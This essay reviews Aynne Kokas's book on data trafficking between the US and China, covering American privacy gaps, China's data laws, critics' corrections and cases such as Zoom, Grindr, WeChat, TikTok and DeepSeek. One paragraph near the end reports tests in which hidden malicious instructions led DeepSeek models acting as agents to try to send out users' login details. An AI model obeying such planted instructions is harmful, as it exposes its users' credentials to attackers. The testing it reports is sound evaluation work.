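# Aynne Kokas's Trafficking Data: The Argument on China and Digital Sovereignty

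## Data trafficking and the American rules that permit it

*Trafficking Data: How China Is Winning the Battle for Digital Sovereignty* is a 2022 book by Aynne Kokas, a media scholar at the University of Virginia. It examines the data that apps, games and household devices collect on people in the United States, and how the Chinese government can gain access to some of it. Kokas faults both American law, which lets companies collect almost any data they like, and Chinese law, which gives the state a claim on the data companies hold. The book defines digital sovereignty as a country's "control over its national digital infrastructures, technologies, and data", as quoted in the Library of Congress's *25 for 25, "Trafficking Data"*. Kokas made a shorter version of the argument in her 2018 article *Platform Patrol*, which used Apple as its main case. She warned there that the United States was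 "effectively ceding authority over vast amounts of data" to China.

Kokas's interest in the subject goes back to her research for an earlier book on Hollywood in China. She had trouble getting online and ended up working in the offices of a firm that helped people get past the Chinese government's internet filters, she said in SpyCast's *Trafficking Data* (2022), an episode of the International Spy Museum's podcast. By April 2020, when the Library of Congress published Breiner's interview with her, *Data and Surveillance in China and the United States* (2020), the project was titled "Data Trafficking: Intimate Trade between China and the United States". The finished book has a chapter on American tech oversight and one on Chinese data governance, followed by chapters on sectors from farming to home appliances. It closes with a proposal for partial reforms that Kokas calls data stabilization.

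### What counts as trafficking

Data trafficking, as the book defines it, happens when a company takes consumers' data for commercial reasons and the data goes "to support a government outside the legal regime users consented to have protect them". Chenhao Ye's (2023) review, *Trafficking Data*, identifies three elements, including the erosion of national boundaries and exploitative agreements between users and platforms. Boundaries erode because a person who signs up for a service in Virginia may be dealing with owners, engineers or servers under another government's authority. Kokas's favorite example of an exploitative agreement is the clause that allows a company to pass data to "third parties", a term she told SpyCast is broad enough to include the Chinese government.

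The last element is the money companies make as they accumulate data. A single purchase or location reveals little about a person, but a company that runs an online game such as Fortnite knows where players are, who their friends are, how competitive they are and how much they will pay to win. When the rapper Travis Scott gave a concert inside Fortnite, the game's operator could add musical taste to that data. Kokas discussed this example in Democracy Paradox's *Aynne Kokas on the Intersection Between Surveillance Capitalism and Chinese Sharp Power* (2022).

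Kokas distinguishes data trafficking from theft and from what she calls data migration. Theft ignores the law, while trafficking keeps up an appearance of legality, as Jaisingh (2025) explains in *When Data becomes Statecraft*. In 2015 the American and Chinese governments agreed not to steal companies' intellectual property by hacking. But Kokas argued in *Platform Patrol* that if an American company forms a joint venture with a Chinese one, information passes between the partners without hacking, as an internal business matter, and the agreement no longer applies. Data migration takes place under published rules, like those of the European Union and Japan, which let people trace their data and demand its removal.

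According to Zeng (2024), in the review *Trafficking Data*, Kokas chose "trafficking" over the neutral term "data transfer" because it implies an abuse of power, "the trading of benefits to achieve consent, and coercion and deception". That wording is close to the United Nations' definition of human trafficking. Here the benefit is a free app or a cheap camera, and the deception is in terms of service that hardly anyone can follow. Coercion is harder to find, since Kokas told Kuo (2022), in the interview *Trafficking Data*, that firms and users take part willingly, for profit, convenience or entertainment. Zeng's description of the concept as "normatively loaded" is fair, because accepting the term means accepting much of the accusation.

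Kokas's definition of data trafficking has also varied. *Grindr and Data Trafficking*, her conference paper of January 2022, applied the term to moving a community's data abroad without clear, informed consent. She told Coda Story that if she signed up for TikTok in the United States and someone accessed her data in another country, that would be trafficking. In written testimony to Congress in 2023, she described it as uncontrolled movement of commercial data across borders "through government pressure". These definitions require different evidence. Terms of service and server logs could settle whether data left the country without meaningful consent. The book's definition also requires showing that the data served a government, which is much harder to document.

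### The chain of argument

The book's case has four steps, and each needs the one before it:

1. American rules are so thin that a company of any nationality can collect detailed data on people in the United States.
2. Ownership, investment and supply ties carry part of that data to companies that must obey Chinese law.
3. Chinese law gives the state a route to the data, through security audits and duties to store certain data in China.
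4. The Chinese state and Chinese firms gain. They can build better products from larger data sets, learn how whole communities behave, and acquire leverage over services on which Americans depend.

In one example, the Chinese manufacturer Haier bought GE Appliances in 2016 for $5.4 billion and began selling internet-connected models under the American brand. Kokas told Democracy Paradox that when she visited Haier in Qingdao with a group of congressional staff, the guide said the firm now considered itself a data company. Haier's platform for these appliances stores data with Baidu, the Chinese search company, and no American law requires the data to stay in the United States. Kokas described the purchase, the link with Baidu and the missing storage rule in her testimony at a hearing of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, *Corporate Complicity* (2023). She said that the United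 States "is taking a risk" that Chinese law will force companies to share what they know about American homes, but she did not claim that Haier had handed over any data.

In the fourth step, Kokas worries more about competition than about spying on individuals, because Chinese platforms can learn from users in both countries while American platforms mostly cannot operate in China. Most people, she told Democracy Paradox, are not interesting surveillance targets. Her other long-term concern is dependence on Chinese firms in farming, health and communications.

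### What American law left open in 2022

The United States had no general federal privacy law in 2022. Congress had instead written rules for particular kinds of data, and several states had added their own.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects patients' data. It does not cover commercial DNA tests, smart watches or fitness trackers, although a watch may record the same heartbeat as a clinic. The protection also ends at the border, which Kokas told Kuo most Americans do not know. Chinese laboratories can be certified to process American medical tests, so health data can lawfully leave the country.

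The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA, requires a parent's consent before a child under 13 discloses personal information online. Kokas found several holes in it:

- The law covers what a child shares, but not what an adult shares about the child.
- Once a parent has consented, a site can freely collect whatever the child discloses.
- The law does not appear to reach data about a household as a whole, such as the recordings of a Google Home or Amazon Alexa speaker in a family kitchen.
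- Teenagers aged 13 and over get nothing from it.

For most other data, protection depended on where a person lived. New York had rules for financial data and Illinois for biometric data such as face scans. California, Virginia and Utah each had a different consumer privacy law. Kokas attributes some of this variation to expertise, since legislators in Sacramento are close to the tech industry, unlike those in Iowa. But she doubts that states can protect data on their own. Many legislatures lack the budget and technical staff, and a company that dislikes one state's rules has a reason to move to another instead of complying.

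Other gaps existed regardless of the type of data. Brokers could buy and sell personal records, and a bank could require a bankrupt company to sell its users' data as an asset. Privately held companies had to disclose very little about how they handled data, so Fortnite users, for instance, had to rely on what the game's owner chose to tell them. Companies that lost data often faced light penalties. After a huge breach in 2013, the retailer Target paid settlements to consumers and to Visa but faced no charges from the federal securities regulator.

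One federal body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, can block a foreign company from buying an American one on security grounds, and Congress widened its powers in 2018. According to *Platform Patrol*, the committee had little power over acquisitions it had already approved, and many transactions fell outside its authority. If a Chinese firm only sells home cameras to American customers, for example, the committee has no acquisition to review.

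This is the most secure part of Kokas's argument. In a severe review for the roundtable *Aynne Kokas's Trafficking Data* (Weinstein, Schaefer and colleagues, 2023), Kendra Schaefer, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, disputes much of what Kokas writes about China. Yet she agrees that the United States has failed to protect its citizens' data, and calls this an argument "that very much needs to be made". Kokas told Democracy Paradox that American, French, German and Chinese companies all exploit American consumers because no broad law stops them. A measure aimed only at Chinese companies would therefore have left most of the collection in place, along with the brokers who resell the data.

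### Why the gap lasted

Light regulation made money for many people. Kokas borrows the term surveillance capitalism from the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, who uses it for business models that profit from tracking and predicting people's behavior. Such models built Silicon Valley, whose growth enriched shareholders, pension funds and political donors. Light regulation also attracted foreign capital, including from China. The US government had its own reason not to regulate more strictly, because Google, Facebook and Amazon extended American power abroad. Kokas finds it "perhaps most challenging" that the same regulatory environment "drives the United States' economic growth", in a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *'How China Is Winning the Battle for Digital Sovereignty'*.

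Kokas connects this to the risk-based approach common in American regulation, in which regulators accept some known and unknown dangers for the sake of economic benefit and regulate the harms they can identify. Under a precautionary approach, which is more common in Europe, they regulate a plausible harm before anyone has shown that it occurs. Kokas prefers precaution for data. This involves a trade-off, because light oversight has in many cases been a source of innovation, as Emily Weinstein observes in the friendliest of the roundtable's three reviews.

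People whom Kokas interviewed in government and in tech companies also cited China as a reason not to regulate. They told her that American platforms needed to operate freely to compete with Chinese ones, and that tighter control of data would mean copying Beijing. She told Coda Story that she did not fully agree. Tech executives have continued to make the argument about competition. *The Need for Tech Regulation Beyond U.S.-China Rivalry* (Thibaut, 2025) describes them warning that regulation and antitrust cases would keep American AI companies from out-innovating China.

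In 2022 Congress came fairly close to passing the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which had support in both parties but would have protected users less than European law does. Kokas gives two reasons why it did not pass. Members from California had local companies to defend. And after the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, data from period-tracking apps and records of clinic visits became part of the abortion dispute, and the earlier consensus on privacy broke up.

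### The pull of Chinese law

Kokas told the 2023 hearing that by declining to regulate, the United States gives its companies an incentive to follow Chinese law rather than making them freer. A company that offends Beijing risks fines, criminal charges and the loss of a huge market. When the ride-hailing firm Didi listed its shares in New York while at odds with Chinese data regulators, its apps disappeared from Chinese app stores almost at once. A company that mishandles American data may face no comparable penalty in the United States, so its lawyers and managers focus on Chinese law.

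Kokas complains in the same testimony that Chinese enforcement is uneven and opaque, which makes penalties uncertain. She argues that companies follow the strictest reading of the law to be safe, because the penalties are severe and nobody knows exactly what the law allows.

How much a better American law would change this depends on whose data is at stake. *Platform Patrol* contrasts Apple's refusal to help the FBI get into an attacker's phone after the San Bernardino shooting of 2015 with its decision, two years later, to move Chinese users' data to a data center under a company funded by a Chinese provincial government. An American privacy law would have done little to change the second decision, because it concerned people in China. The case for such a law is more persuasive for users in the United States, because Congress could impose a duty that conflicts with Beijing's demands, and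 a company would then have to weigh the penalties for violating each.

### The Zoom case

The book opens with activists in the United States who lost access to an American service because of Chinese politics. In May and June 2020, activists used Zoom, the video-meeting company based in San Jose, California, to commemorate the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Zoom shut down an online memorial and closed the accounts of activists in both the United States and China, saying it had followed Chinese law. At the time, Zoom had more than 700 engineers in China and, as Jaisingh reports from the book, depended heavily on the Chinese market.

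That December federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Xinjiang Jin, a Zoom employee in China, with conspiracy to commit interstate harassment and conspiracy to transfer a means of identification, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings*. Jin was the company's main liaison with Chinese police and intelligence services, Reuters reported, and allegedly helped to end at least four meetings, some with survivors of the massacre. According to Hong (2020), in *Zoom executive accused of disrupting calls at China's behest*, prosecutors said that Jin had invented reasons for suspending the accounts of hosts in New York. The Department of Justice later extended the case to ten defendants, including six officers of China's Ministry of Public Security and two officials of the Cyberspace Administration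 of China, which leads the country's data regulation. Jin was not in American custody when the first charges came, the allegations were untested in court, and Zoom faced no penalty.

Kokas treats the episode as a warning that Americans cannot count on American protections when a company needs Beijing's goodwill, and it supports that conclusion well. It also suggests that Beijing can work through companies' staff in China, which officials and researchers had long feared, according to Axios's *U.S. charges China-based Zoom employee for disrupting Tiananmen commemoration event* (2020). If prosecutors are right that the reasons were invented, Jin had to mislead colleagues to get the accounts closed, and "we followed Chinese law" does not fully explain what happened.

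The case is an awkward example of data trafficking, though. Closing an account is censorship. The book's definition requires a company to extract data for profit and pass it on to serve a government, and no company did that here. The charge about means of identification does concern personal data, but it alleges a crime, and trafficking in Kokas's sense at least appears legal. American law did apply, since prosecutors found two offenses to charge, but the United States had no rule that made the company answer for the conduct.

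Her charges against American companies in general need the same care. She accuses them of building the system of collection that Chinese companies learned from, with its unreadable terms, secret algorithms and offshore registrations, and of giving in to Beijing to do business in China. Neither is trafficking by itself. Facebook's collection of data to sell advertising is surveillance capitalism, and a Chinese user whose iCloud files are stored on a Chinese server is still subject to their own government. Apple's move comes closer to the definition because, as *Platform Patrol* mentions in passing, some people with American Apple accounts reported notices that their data was moving too.

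### Ye's objections

The first of Ye's two complaints about the whole chain is that Kokas never discusses her method. The Miller Center, the University of Virginia institute where she holds a chair, says the book is based on years of fieldwork in both countries and a large collection of corporate and policy documents, and Kokas has spoken of interviewing officials and people in the industry. But readers cannot tell how she chose her cases or whether she looked for counterexamples, such as a Chinese-owned company that kept American data out of China. This omission matters much more for her claims about what companies and officials do with data out of public view than for her account of American law, which anyone can check against the statutes.

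Ye also objects to the book's contrast between a liberal America and an illiberal China. Ye argues that much of what Kokas calls trafficking grows out of economic liberalism, in lightly governed markets where companies may gather and sell what they can. Kokas's own chapter on the United States supports this. Her definition of trafficking isn't limited to any country, so applying it evenly weakens the contrast further. American intelligence agencies have obtained user data from American platforms through secret court orders, and from the 1970s to 2018 they used a Swiss encryption company, Crypto AG, to read the messages of governments that bought its machines. Kokas raises both examples herself. In the interview with Breiner, she answers that China's claim on its companies' data is larger in scale and is a condition of doing business there. This is a claim about what Chinese law requires,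 so it has to be checked against the text of the laws.

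## What China's three data laws require

Kokas uses the term cyber sovereignty for the Chinese government's claim to control servers, user data and technology firms at home and abroad. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, lists the protection of "cyberspace sovereignty" among its aims. The Data Security Law followed in September 2021 and the Personal Information Protection Law that November. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is both a party organ and a state agency, coordinates enforcement of all three. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the trade consultant Cory (2026) points out that because of this dual role, a company often cannot tell whether a CAC decision reflects regulatory policy or party direction.

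### The Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law binds "network operators", which *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018), DigiChina's translation, defines as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. That covers almost any company with computer systems in mainland China. Operators must keep network logs for at least six months, delete banned content and report it to the authorities. They need consent to collect personal information or pass it to others. Messaging services and internet providers must also check their users' real identities.

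Article 28 is the most important provision for Kokas's argument. It requires operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security agencies when those agencies protect national security or investigate crimes. A company that keeps refusing faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (up to about $72,000), and the responsible staff face fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The law does not define technical support. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst who reviewed the book in the roundtable by Weinstein and colleagues, accepts that the wording lets the government compel companies to work with the security services, but he doubts that it clearly covers encryption keys or real-time data.

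Operators of critical information infrastructure have heavier duties. This infrastructure includes networks in fields such as energy, transport and finance whose failure, or whose leaked data, could seriously harm national security or the public. China's cabinet, the State Council, sets the exact scope. Under Article 37, operators must store in mainland China the personal information and "important data" they collect or produce in their operations there. They may send it abroad only if this is "truly necessary" for business, and only after a security assessment. In the original law, a violation could bring a fine of up to 500,000 yuan and the loss of a business license.

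The 2017 text let the police freeze the assets of foreigners who attacked China's critical infrastructure and caused serious consequences, but it placed no general duty on companies outside the country.

### The mistake about government-run servers

Kokas misreads the storage rule. In her roundtable review, Kendra Schaefer quotes the book as saying that firms in China must "legally store their data in Chinese government-run servers", and she notes that several chapters repeat the claim. Kokas made it again in the interview with Kuo, but only about critical information infrastructure. Schaefer objects that no Chinese data law requires companies to store commercial data on state-run servers. Article 37 supports her, since it requires operators to store the data in China but doesn't specify who must own the servers.

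Schaefer thinks Kokas probably combined this storage rule with a separate restriction on foreign ownership. The industry ministry effectively denies operating permits to data centers and cloud services that are more than 50% foreign-owned. A foreign cloud company therefore needs a Chinese partner, but the partner can be private. Microsoft works with 21Vianet, and Amazon Web Services works with Sinnet. Schaefer describes both partners as privately held.

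Apple is the exception because its partner is state-owned. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) describes Apple's data center in Guizhou province as a response to the storage rule. Kokas's description fits Apple, but the law did not require the company to choose a state-owned partner. Kokas also claims that Tesla had to put its data on government-run servers. The articles she cites report that Tesla opened a data center in Shanghai to comply with local storage rules, and that no information was available on where and how Tesla hosted the data.

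Whether the government or a private company runs the servers in China affects how the state would get the data. Officials would already hold data on servers they ran, but to get data from a private company's servers they need the company's help or some other means of access. The duties to cooperate therefore matter more than the location of the servers. Schaefer concedes that this distinction may look like hair-splitting. Storing data in China does bring it closer to the state, and even private data centers above a certain size often have ties to local governments or state-backed investors.

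The storage rule also covers only data from operations in mainland China. It does not require a Chinese-owned app to bring its American users' data to China. Charles Dunst misses this too in his review for the Council on Foreign Relations, where he writes that after a Chinese company bought the dating app Grindr, the 2017 law put the Chinese government in charge of safeguarding data on millions of American users. Article 37 would have had that effect only if Grindr had counted as critical infrastructure, had collected the data in mainland China and had then stored it with the state. Even in China, the article does not require companies to store data with the state.

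In her published reply to the roundtable, Kokas answers Schaefer on censorship at the messaging app WeChat but does not mention the servers. In her July 2023 testimony to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, she described the data only as stored in China, which is accurate for the operators and data that the rule covers.

### The Data Security Law

The 2021 law applies to anyone who handles data in mainland China. It defines data as any record of information "in electronic or other form", which includes paper files. It also allows China to pursue people abroad whose handling of data harms its national security, its public interest or the rights of its citizens and organizations, according to DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021).

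Article 21 sets up a system for grading data by how much damage its loss or misuse could do. Ministries and regions draw up catalogs of important data, which needs special protection. A stricter category, "core national data", covers matters such as national security and the "lifelines of the national economy". Companies that break the rules for core data can be fined up to 10 million yuan. Those that handle important data must regularly send the authorities a risk assessment, including the types and amounts they hold. Officials can then see what data a company has without receiving the data itself. Triolo thinks one of the main purposes of China's data rules is to map what the big platforms hold in this way.

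Under Article 24, the state reviews any handling of data that affects or may affect national security, and its decisions are final. Kokas told Kuo that the law lets the government conduct national security audits of firms in China that gather user data. This is close to the text, but a firm's data handling is subject to review only if it affects or may affect national security. The article does not specify what reviewers may inspect, copy or keep. A review could expose user data to officials, but the law does not make this automatic.

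Article 36 bars companies and individuals from giving data stored in mainland China to foreign courts or police without Chinese approval. If an American court ordered a company to produce records from a server in Shanghai, the company would need that approval first. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan and may lose its license. The maximum fine for refusing to give data to China's own security agencies is a tenth as large.

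### Did the 2021 laws widen the state's access?

Triolo argues that the two 2021 laws contain "no specific new authorities" giving police or security services more access to companies' data. The main test of this claim is Article 35 of the Data Security Law. It requires police and state security agencies to follow "strict approval procedures" when they obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes, and it requires the organizations and individuals concerned to cooperate.

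Triolo is right in one respect. The article treats the agencies' power to obtain data as something they already have, and then makes its use subject to approval. But it also places a clearer and wider duty on companies and people. In 2017 network operators had to give technical support, and it was uncertain whether this included data. Since 2021, every organization or person concerned has had to cooperate when the agencies obtain data. Refusal carries a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, the same range as in the 2017 law. Triolo's claim therefore holds for the agencies' formal powers, but it understates what the law now requires of companies. Encryption keys remain a gray area.

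The reach of Article 35 is also unclear. Article 36 covers only data stored in mainland China, but Article 35 has no such limit. The law mainly governs data handling inside the mainland, and "handling" includes storing, using and transmitting data. An engineer in Beijing who opens a file on a server in Virginia is therefore arguably handling data in China. This reading would support Kokas's argument better than the storage rule does, because it covers data that was never stored on a Chinese server. The argument is much weaker for data that nobody in China can open.

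The National Intelligence Law, also from 2017, adds a broader duty for all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law. Cory calls this a "standing cooperation obligation" and argues that it makes Chinese firms' overseas data accessible to the state even if nobody has told the firms to collect it. Triolo objects that China's security and intelligence laws do not provide for handing over data in bulk on demand, and that the government has never published rules for implementing these laws.

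Both readings go further than the text of the intelligence law, which does not list what officers may demand. The law therefore cannot establish that all of a company's data is open to them, but it also gives a company little basis for refusing a request. Cory adds that no independent court can review the state's access and that nothing requires the state to disclose it. Kokas treats the law's vagueness as a reason for precaution.

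Cory is less convincing when he claims that the state faces no constraint equivalent to those on companies. Officials need approval under Article 35, must keep personal data confidential, and may use what they learn in cybersecurity work only to protect cybersecurity. They can face discipline for breaking these rules, but the weakness is that the state enforces them against itself.

### The Personal Information Protection Law

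China's privacy law lets people ask a company what data it holds about them, obtain a copy, correct errors and, in many cases, have the data deleted. Americans lacked these rights under federal law in 2022. A company generally needs consent or another legal ground to use personal information. In serious cases, regulators can fine it up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, far more than the fine for refusing to help the police. The law also binds state agencies, but they need not notify a person when notice would hinder their official duties, so a user may never learn that an agency has looked at their data.

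The law applies to personal information handled in China, including information about foreigners. It also applies to companies abroad that offer products or services to people in China or analyze their behavior. An American online shop with customers in Shanghai could fall under it without having an office there. The State Council of China's *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024), in force since January 2025, repeats this rule. The rule for companies abroad covers the data of people in China, so it doesn't extend to an American who uses a Chinese app in Ohio.

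A company that wants to send personal information out of China has three main routes:

- **Security assessment:** The CAC examines the transfer and decides whether it can go ahead.
- **Standard contract:** The company signs the official contract with the foreign recipient and files it with the authorities.
- **Certification:** A body approved by the CAC certifies the company's transfers. The detailed rules took effect in January 2026.

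In March 2024 the CAC eased the rules. It raised the number of people whose data triggers a security assessment from 100,000 to 1 million. It also exempted transfers of non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people and some routine transfers, such as those needed for online purchases.

Suppose a retailer wants to send its foreign head office non-sensitive data on 600,000 customers in China over one year. The retailer does not run critical infrastructure, the records contain no important data, and no special exemption applies. The retailer would have needed a security assessment under the 2022 threshold, but it can use a standard contract or certification under the 2024 one. The table compares this transfer with a smaller and a larger one.

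| Customers whose data the retailer exports | 2022 rules | 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | Standard contract or certification | Exempt |
| 600,000 | Security assessment | Standard contract or certification |
| 1.2 million | Security assessment | Security assessment |

This helps the retailer, which no longer needs the CAC's approval before the data leaves China. Large platforms gain less, because a company can easily pass 1 million users in a country with 1.09 billion people online. Important data still needs an assessment however many people it covers, and the term remains loosely defined. Companies must identify important data themselves, but they only have to apply for an assessment if a regulator has told them, or announced publicly, that their data counts as important. Some free-trade zones now publish lists of restricted data and let companies export the rest more freely, but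 the national grading system limits what these zones can allow.

Enforcement has continued alongside the easing. In September 2025 the authorities penalized Dior for sending personal information to its French parent company without approval. Under audit rules in force since May 2025, a company that handles data on more than 10 million people must check its compliance with the privacy law at least every two years. The CAC can also order an outside audit when it sees a serious risk, but the rules don't define that threshold. Cory argues that this gives the state a continuous view of companies. A compliance audit is still different from a demand for users' records, so evidence of audits doesn't show that the state demands records.

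The export rules slow data leaving China but place no comparable barrier on foreign data coming in. Cory summarizes the strategy as "control the outflow, expand the inflow". The rules plainly control the outflow, but the government's aim of expanding the inflow is an inference. Cory acknowledges that public evidence cannot settle whether China deliberately gathers data overseas or gets access to it as a by-product of commercial expansion.

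### The amended Cybersecurity Law

China amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 1, 2026. The amendment added state support for artificial intelligence and an explicit commitment to Communist Party leadership of cybersecurity work. It also raised many fines and renumbered most of the articles, so the article numbers cited in Kokas's book and the reviews no longer match the current text.

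| Provision | 2017 article | Current article | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support to police and security agencies | 28 | 30 | None of substance |
| Local storage for critical infrastructure | 37 | 39 | None of substance |
| Fine for refusing technical support | 69 | 70 | None; still up to 500,000 yuan |
| Fine for failing to protect a network | 59 | 61 | Maximum up from 1 million to 10 million yuan |
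| Harmful conduct from abroad | 75 | 77 | Covers any threat to China's cybersecurity |

CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), omits Article 70 and misnumbers several later articles. Article 70, which includes the fine for refusing to help the security agencies, appears in the Japanese translation in JETRO's *国家安全保障に係る主要な法制度* (2026).

The fine for refusing technical support stayed the same while other penalties rose sharply. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that an operator of critical infrastructure can now be fined 10 million yuan, about $1.43 million, if its security failures cause especially grave harm. A large company could easily afford the fine for refusing support. If such companies comply anyway, it is probably less because of this fine than because they depend more widely on official goodwill, as Kokas argues.

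The change to Article 77, made after the book appeared, strengthens Kokas's claim about the law's reach abroad. The old article covered foreign attacks and other activities that endangered critical infrastructure and had serious consequences. The new one makes people and organizations abroad liable for anything they do that endangers China's cybersecurity, and allows sanctions such as asset freezes when the consequences are serious. Cory warns that it could catch foreign cloud and data companies that process information related to China anywhere in the world. But the article punishes harmful conduct and does not require foreign companies to give their users' data to the Chinese state.

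## Whether the Chinese state obtains and uses foreign users' data

Chinese law gives officials several ways to demand data from companies, but the law alone is not evidence of how often they do so, or whether they have ever asked for data on people abroad. A case would fully support Kokas's argument only if a company put foreign users' data within China's reach and officials then obtained and used it. Most of the documented cases show only that people in China could access the data.

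### Grindr, Syngenta and BGI

Grindr is an American dating app for gay, bisexual and transgender people, and its records include users' HIV status and sexual preferences. The Chinese company Beijing Kunlun Tech bought 60% of it in 2016 and the rest in 2018. American officials forced Kunlun to sell, and in 2020 it sold the app to San Vicente Acquisition, a California-based group that had ties to Kunlun, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' review. Reuters reported in 2019, citing former employees, that Kunlun had given engineers in Beijing access to the personal information of millions of Americans, including private messages and HIV status. Reuters found no evidence that anyone had misused the database.

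The claim that Kunlun's staff had access to Grindr's data is therefore based on reporting, while the Chinese state's access is inferred from the law. In the Council's review, Charles Dunst complains that the sale did not make Chinese state-owned servers delete the data, but this complaint relies on the mistake about government-run servers. His worry is still reasonable, because engineers who could read the database could also have copied it, and the sale would not have retrieved any copies.

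Syngenta, which sells seeds and pesticides, belongs to the Chinese state-owned group ChemChina. In 2021 its farm-management software, AgriEdge, covered more than 10.5 million acres of American farmland, a little under 3% of the country's cropland. State ownership gives Beijing influence over the company even without a security law, but the acreage does not show that officials have looked at farmers' data. In her reply to the roundtable by Weinstein and colleagues, Kokas argues mainly that American farms depend on the software and would need costly and complex replacements if Beijing chose to exercise its power over Chinese companies. That risk exists even if no data leaves the United States, although in 2021 it affected only a small part of American farming.

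The Chinese genomics company BGI bought Complete Genomics, a DNA-sequencing company in California, in 2013. Emily Weinstein writes in the roundtable that the lack of barriers to foreign investment probably helped start BGI's rise to global dominance in sequencing. This supports Kokas's claim that American openness helps Chinese competitors, but it isn't an example of data trafficking without evidence that customers' genetic data went to China and served the government there.

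### WeChat

The sharpest factual dispute about the book is over WeChat, the messaging app owned by the Chinese company Tencent. Kokas writes that it censors content by Chinese government standards "even for users outside of China", citing a 2020 study by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Kendra Schaefer objects that the study found that WeChat did not censor messages between users abroad. It did monitor the documents and images these users sent each other, and used them to improve its censorship of users in China.

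Kokas replies that the study also describes a group of people abroad whom WeChat does censor. Anyone who first registers with a mainland Chinese phone number accepts WeChat's Chinese terms of service and remains subject to them, and to political censorship, even after switching to a foreign number. Kokas calls these people WeChat's main users outside China. Her reply is correct about these accounts, but the sentence in the book covered everyone abroad, so Schaefer's correction is also right.

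The monitoring of files matters more to Kokas's argument than the censorship does, although her reply doesn't mention the monitoring. WeChat took data from users abroad without their knowledge and used it for censorship that the Chinese government requires. This fits the definition of data trafficking better than the Grindr case does. No official had to receive the files, because WeChat used them for the government's purpose itself.

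### TikTok's European users

The best official evidence since the book's publication comes from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025), which supervises TikTok's compliance with privacy law for the European Union. In May 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. TikTok had stored European users' data in Singapore and the United States, but staff in China could access it remotely. TikTok's October 2021 privacy policy did not name China or mention this access. TikTok corrected the policy in December 2022.

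TikTok also told the regulator throughout the inquiry that it kept no European data on servers in China. In April 2025 it admitted that this was wrong. It had discovered in February that Chinese servers had held some data, which it said it had since deleted. The regulator opened a second inquiry that July, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited's transfers* (2025). The episode supports Kokas's complaint that users cannot check what companies tell them, since even a regulator with legal powers relied on a false statement for years.

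The regulator faulted TikTok for failing to show that data accessed from China had protection essentially equal to that in Europe. Its announcement does not report that Chinese officials obtained anyone's data. In its own assessment, TikTok had identified Chinese laws that fall short of European standards, including the Cybersecurity Law and the National Intelligence Law, but it maintains that these laws do not apply to remote access. The regulator concluded that TikTok had never properly addressed "potential access by Chinese authorities".

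In June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law. The law firm Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, a regulator can find a breach based on a gap in the company's own assessment, without investigating Chinese law itself. But the court set aside the corrective orders and told the regulator to reconsider them, because it had refused to consider one of TikTok's expert opinions on Chinese law and had not explained why Project Clover, TikTok's program for masking and protecting European data, did not justify a milder remedy. The judge dealt with the fines in a separate judgment on June 30. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that at that point TikTok could still send data to China while the regulator reconsidered.

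### DeepSeek

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, openly stores its users' data in China. In *DeepSeek and the China data question*, Christakis traces how the company's privacy policy changed. In the December 2024 version, DeepSeek did not say where it kept data. In February 2025 it told European users that its servers were in China, and in its December 2025 policy it tells users everywhere that it collects, processes and stores their data there.

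Christakis argues that DeepSeek's collection of users' data is mostly not a "transfer" under European law. In a typical transfer, a company's European branch collects data and exports it to the head office, whereas DeepSeek's users send their prompts straight to servers in China. The GDPR's rules on security, consent and users' rights still apply, but the transfer rules that TikTok broke do not.

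Kokas's definition is similarly hard to apply to DeepSeek. The company collects data commercially, and Chinese security agencies can demand what it stores. But trafficking takes data outside the legal system that users agreed to, and anyone who accepts DeepSeek's current privacy policy has formally agreed to storage in China. The 2024 policy, which did not specify where data was stored, fits the definition better. Kokas could answer that hardly anyone reads these policies, since she treats unreadable terms as part of the exploitation. The definition also requires support for a government, and Christakis's account does not show that DeepSeek has given data to the state. The company has not explained what access Chinese authorities might have.

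Users can avoid the problem by running the model themselves. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and an organization can download them onto its own servers. Prompts then stay on those servers, so DeepSeek can't hand them over to the Chinese state.

Using DeepSeek's models still carries other risks, but these are separate from Kokas's concern about data stored under Chinese law. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's 2025 models on its own machines, using them as agents that carry out tasks. Text containing hidden malicious instructions led the most robust of these models to try to send out users' login details in 37% of cases, against an average of 4% for the American models. The details would go to whoever planted the instructions, who need not have any connection with China. Security researchers also found altered copies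 of DeepSeek's models that could run harmful code.

### Mosaic theory and the national data corpus

Mosaic theory holds that harmless pieces of data become revealing when someone combines them. Suppose a delivery app has a woman's address, a fitness app shows she runs near a naval base every morning, and a payment app shows she has fallen behind on a loan. Together, these records identify someone who may work at the base and needs money. Kokas also describes a "national data corpus", which, according to Zeng, China gathers from inside and outside its borders.

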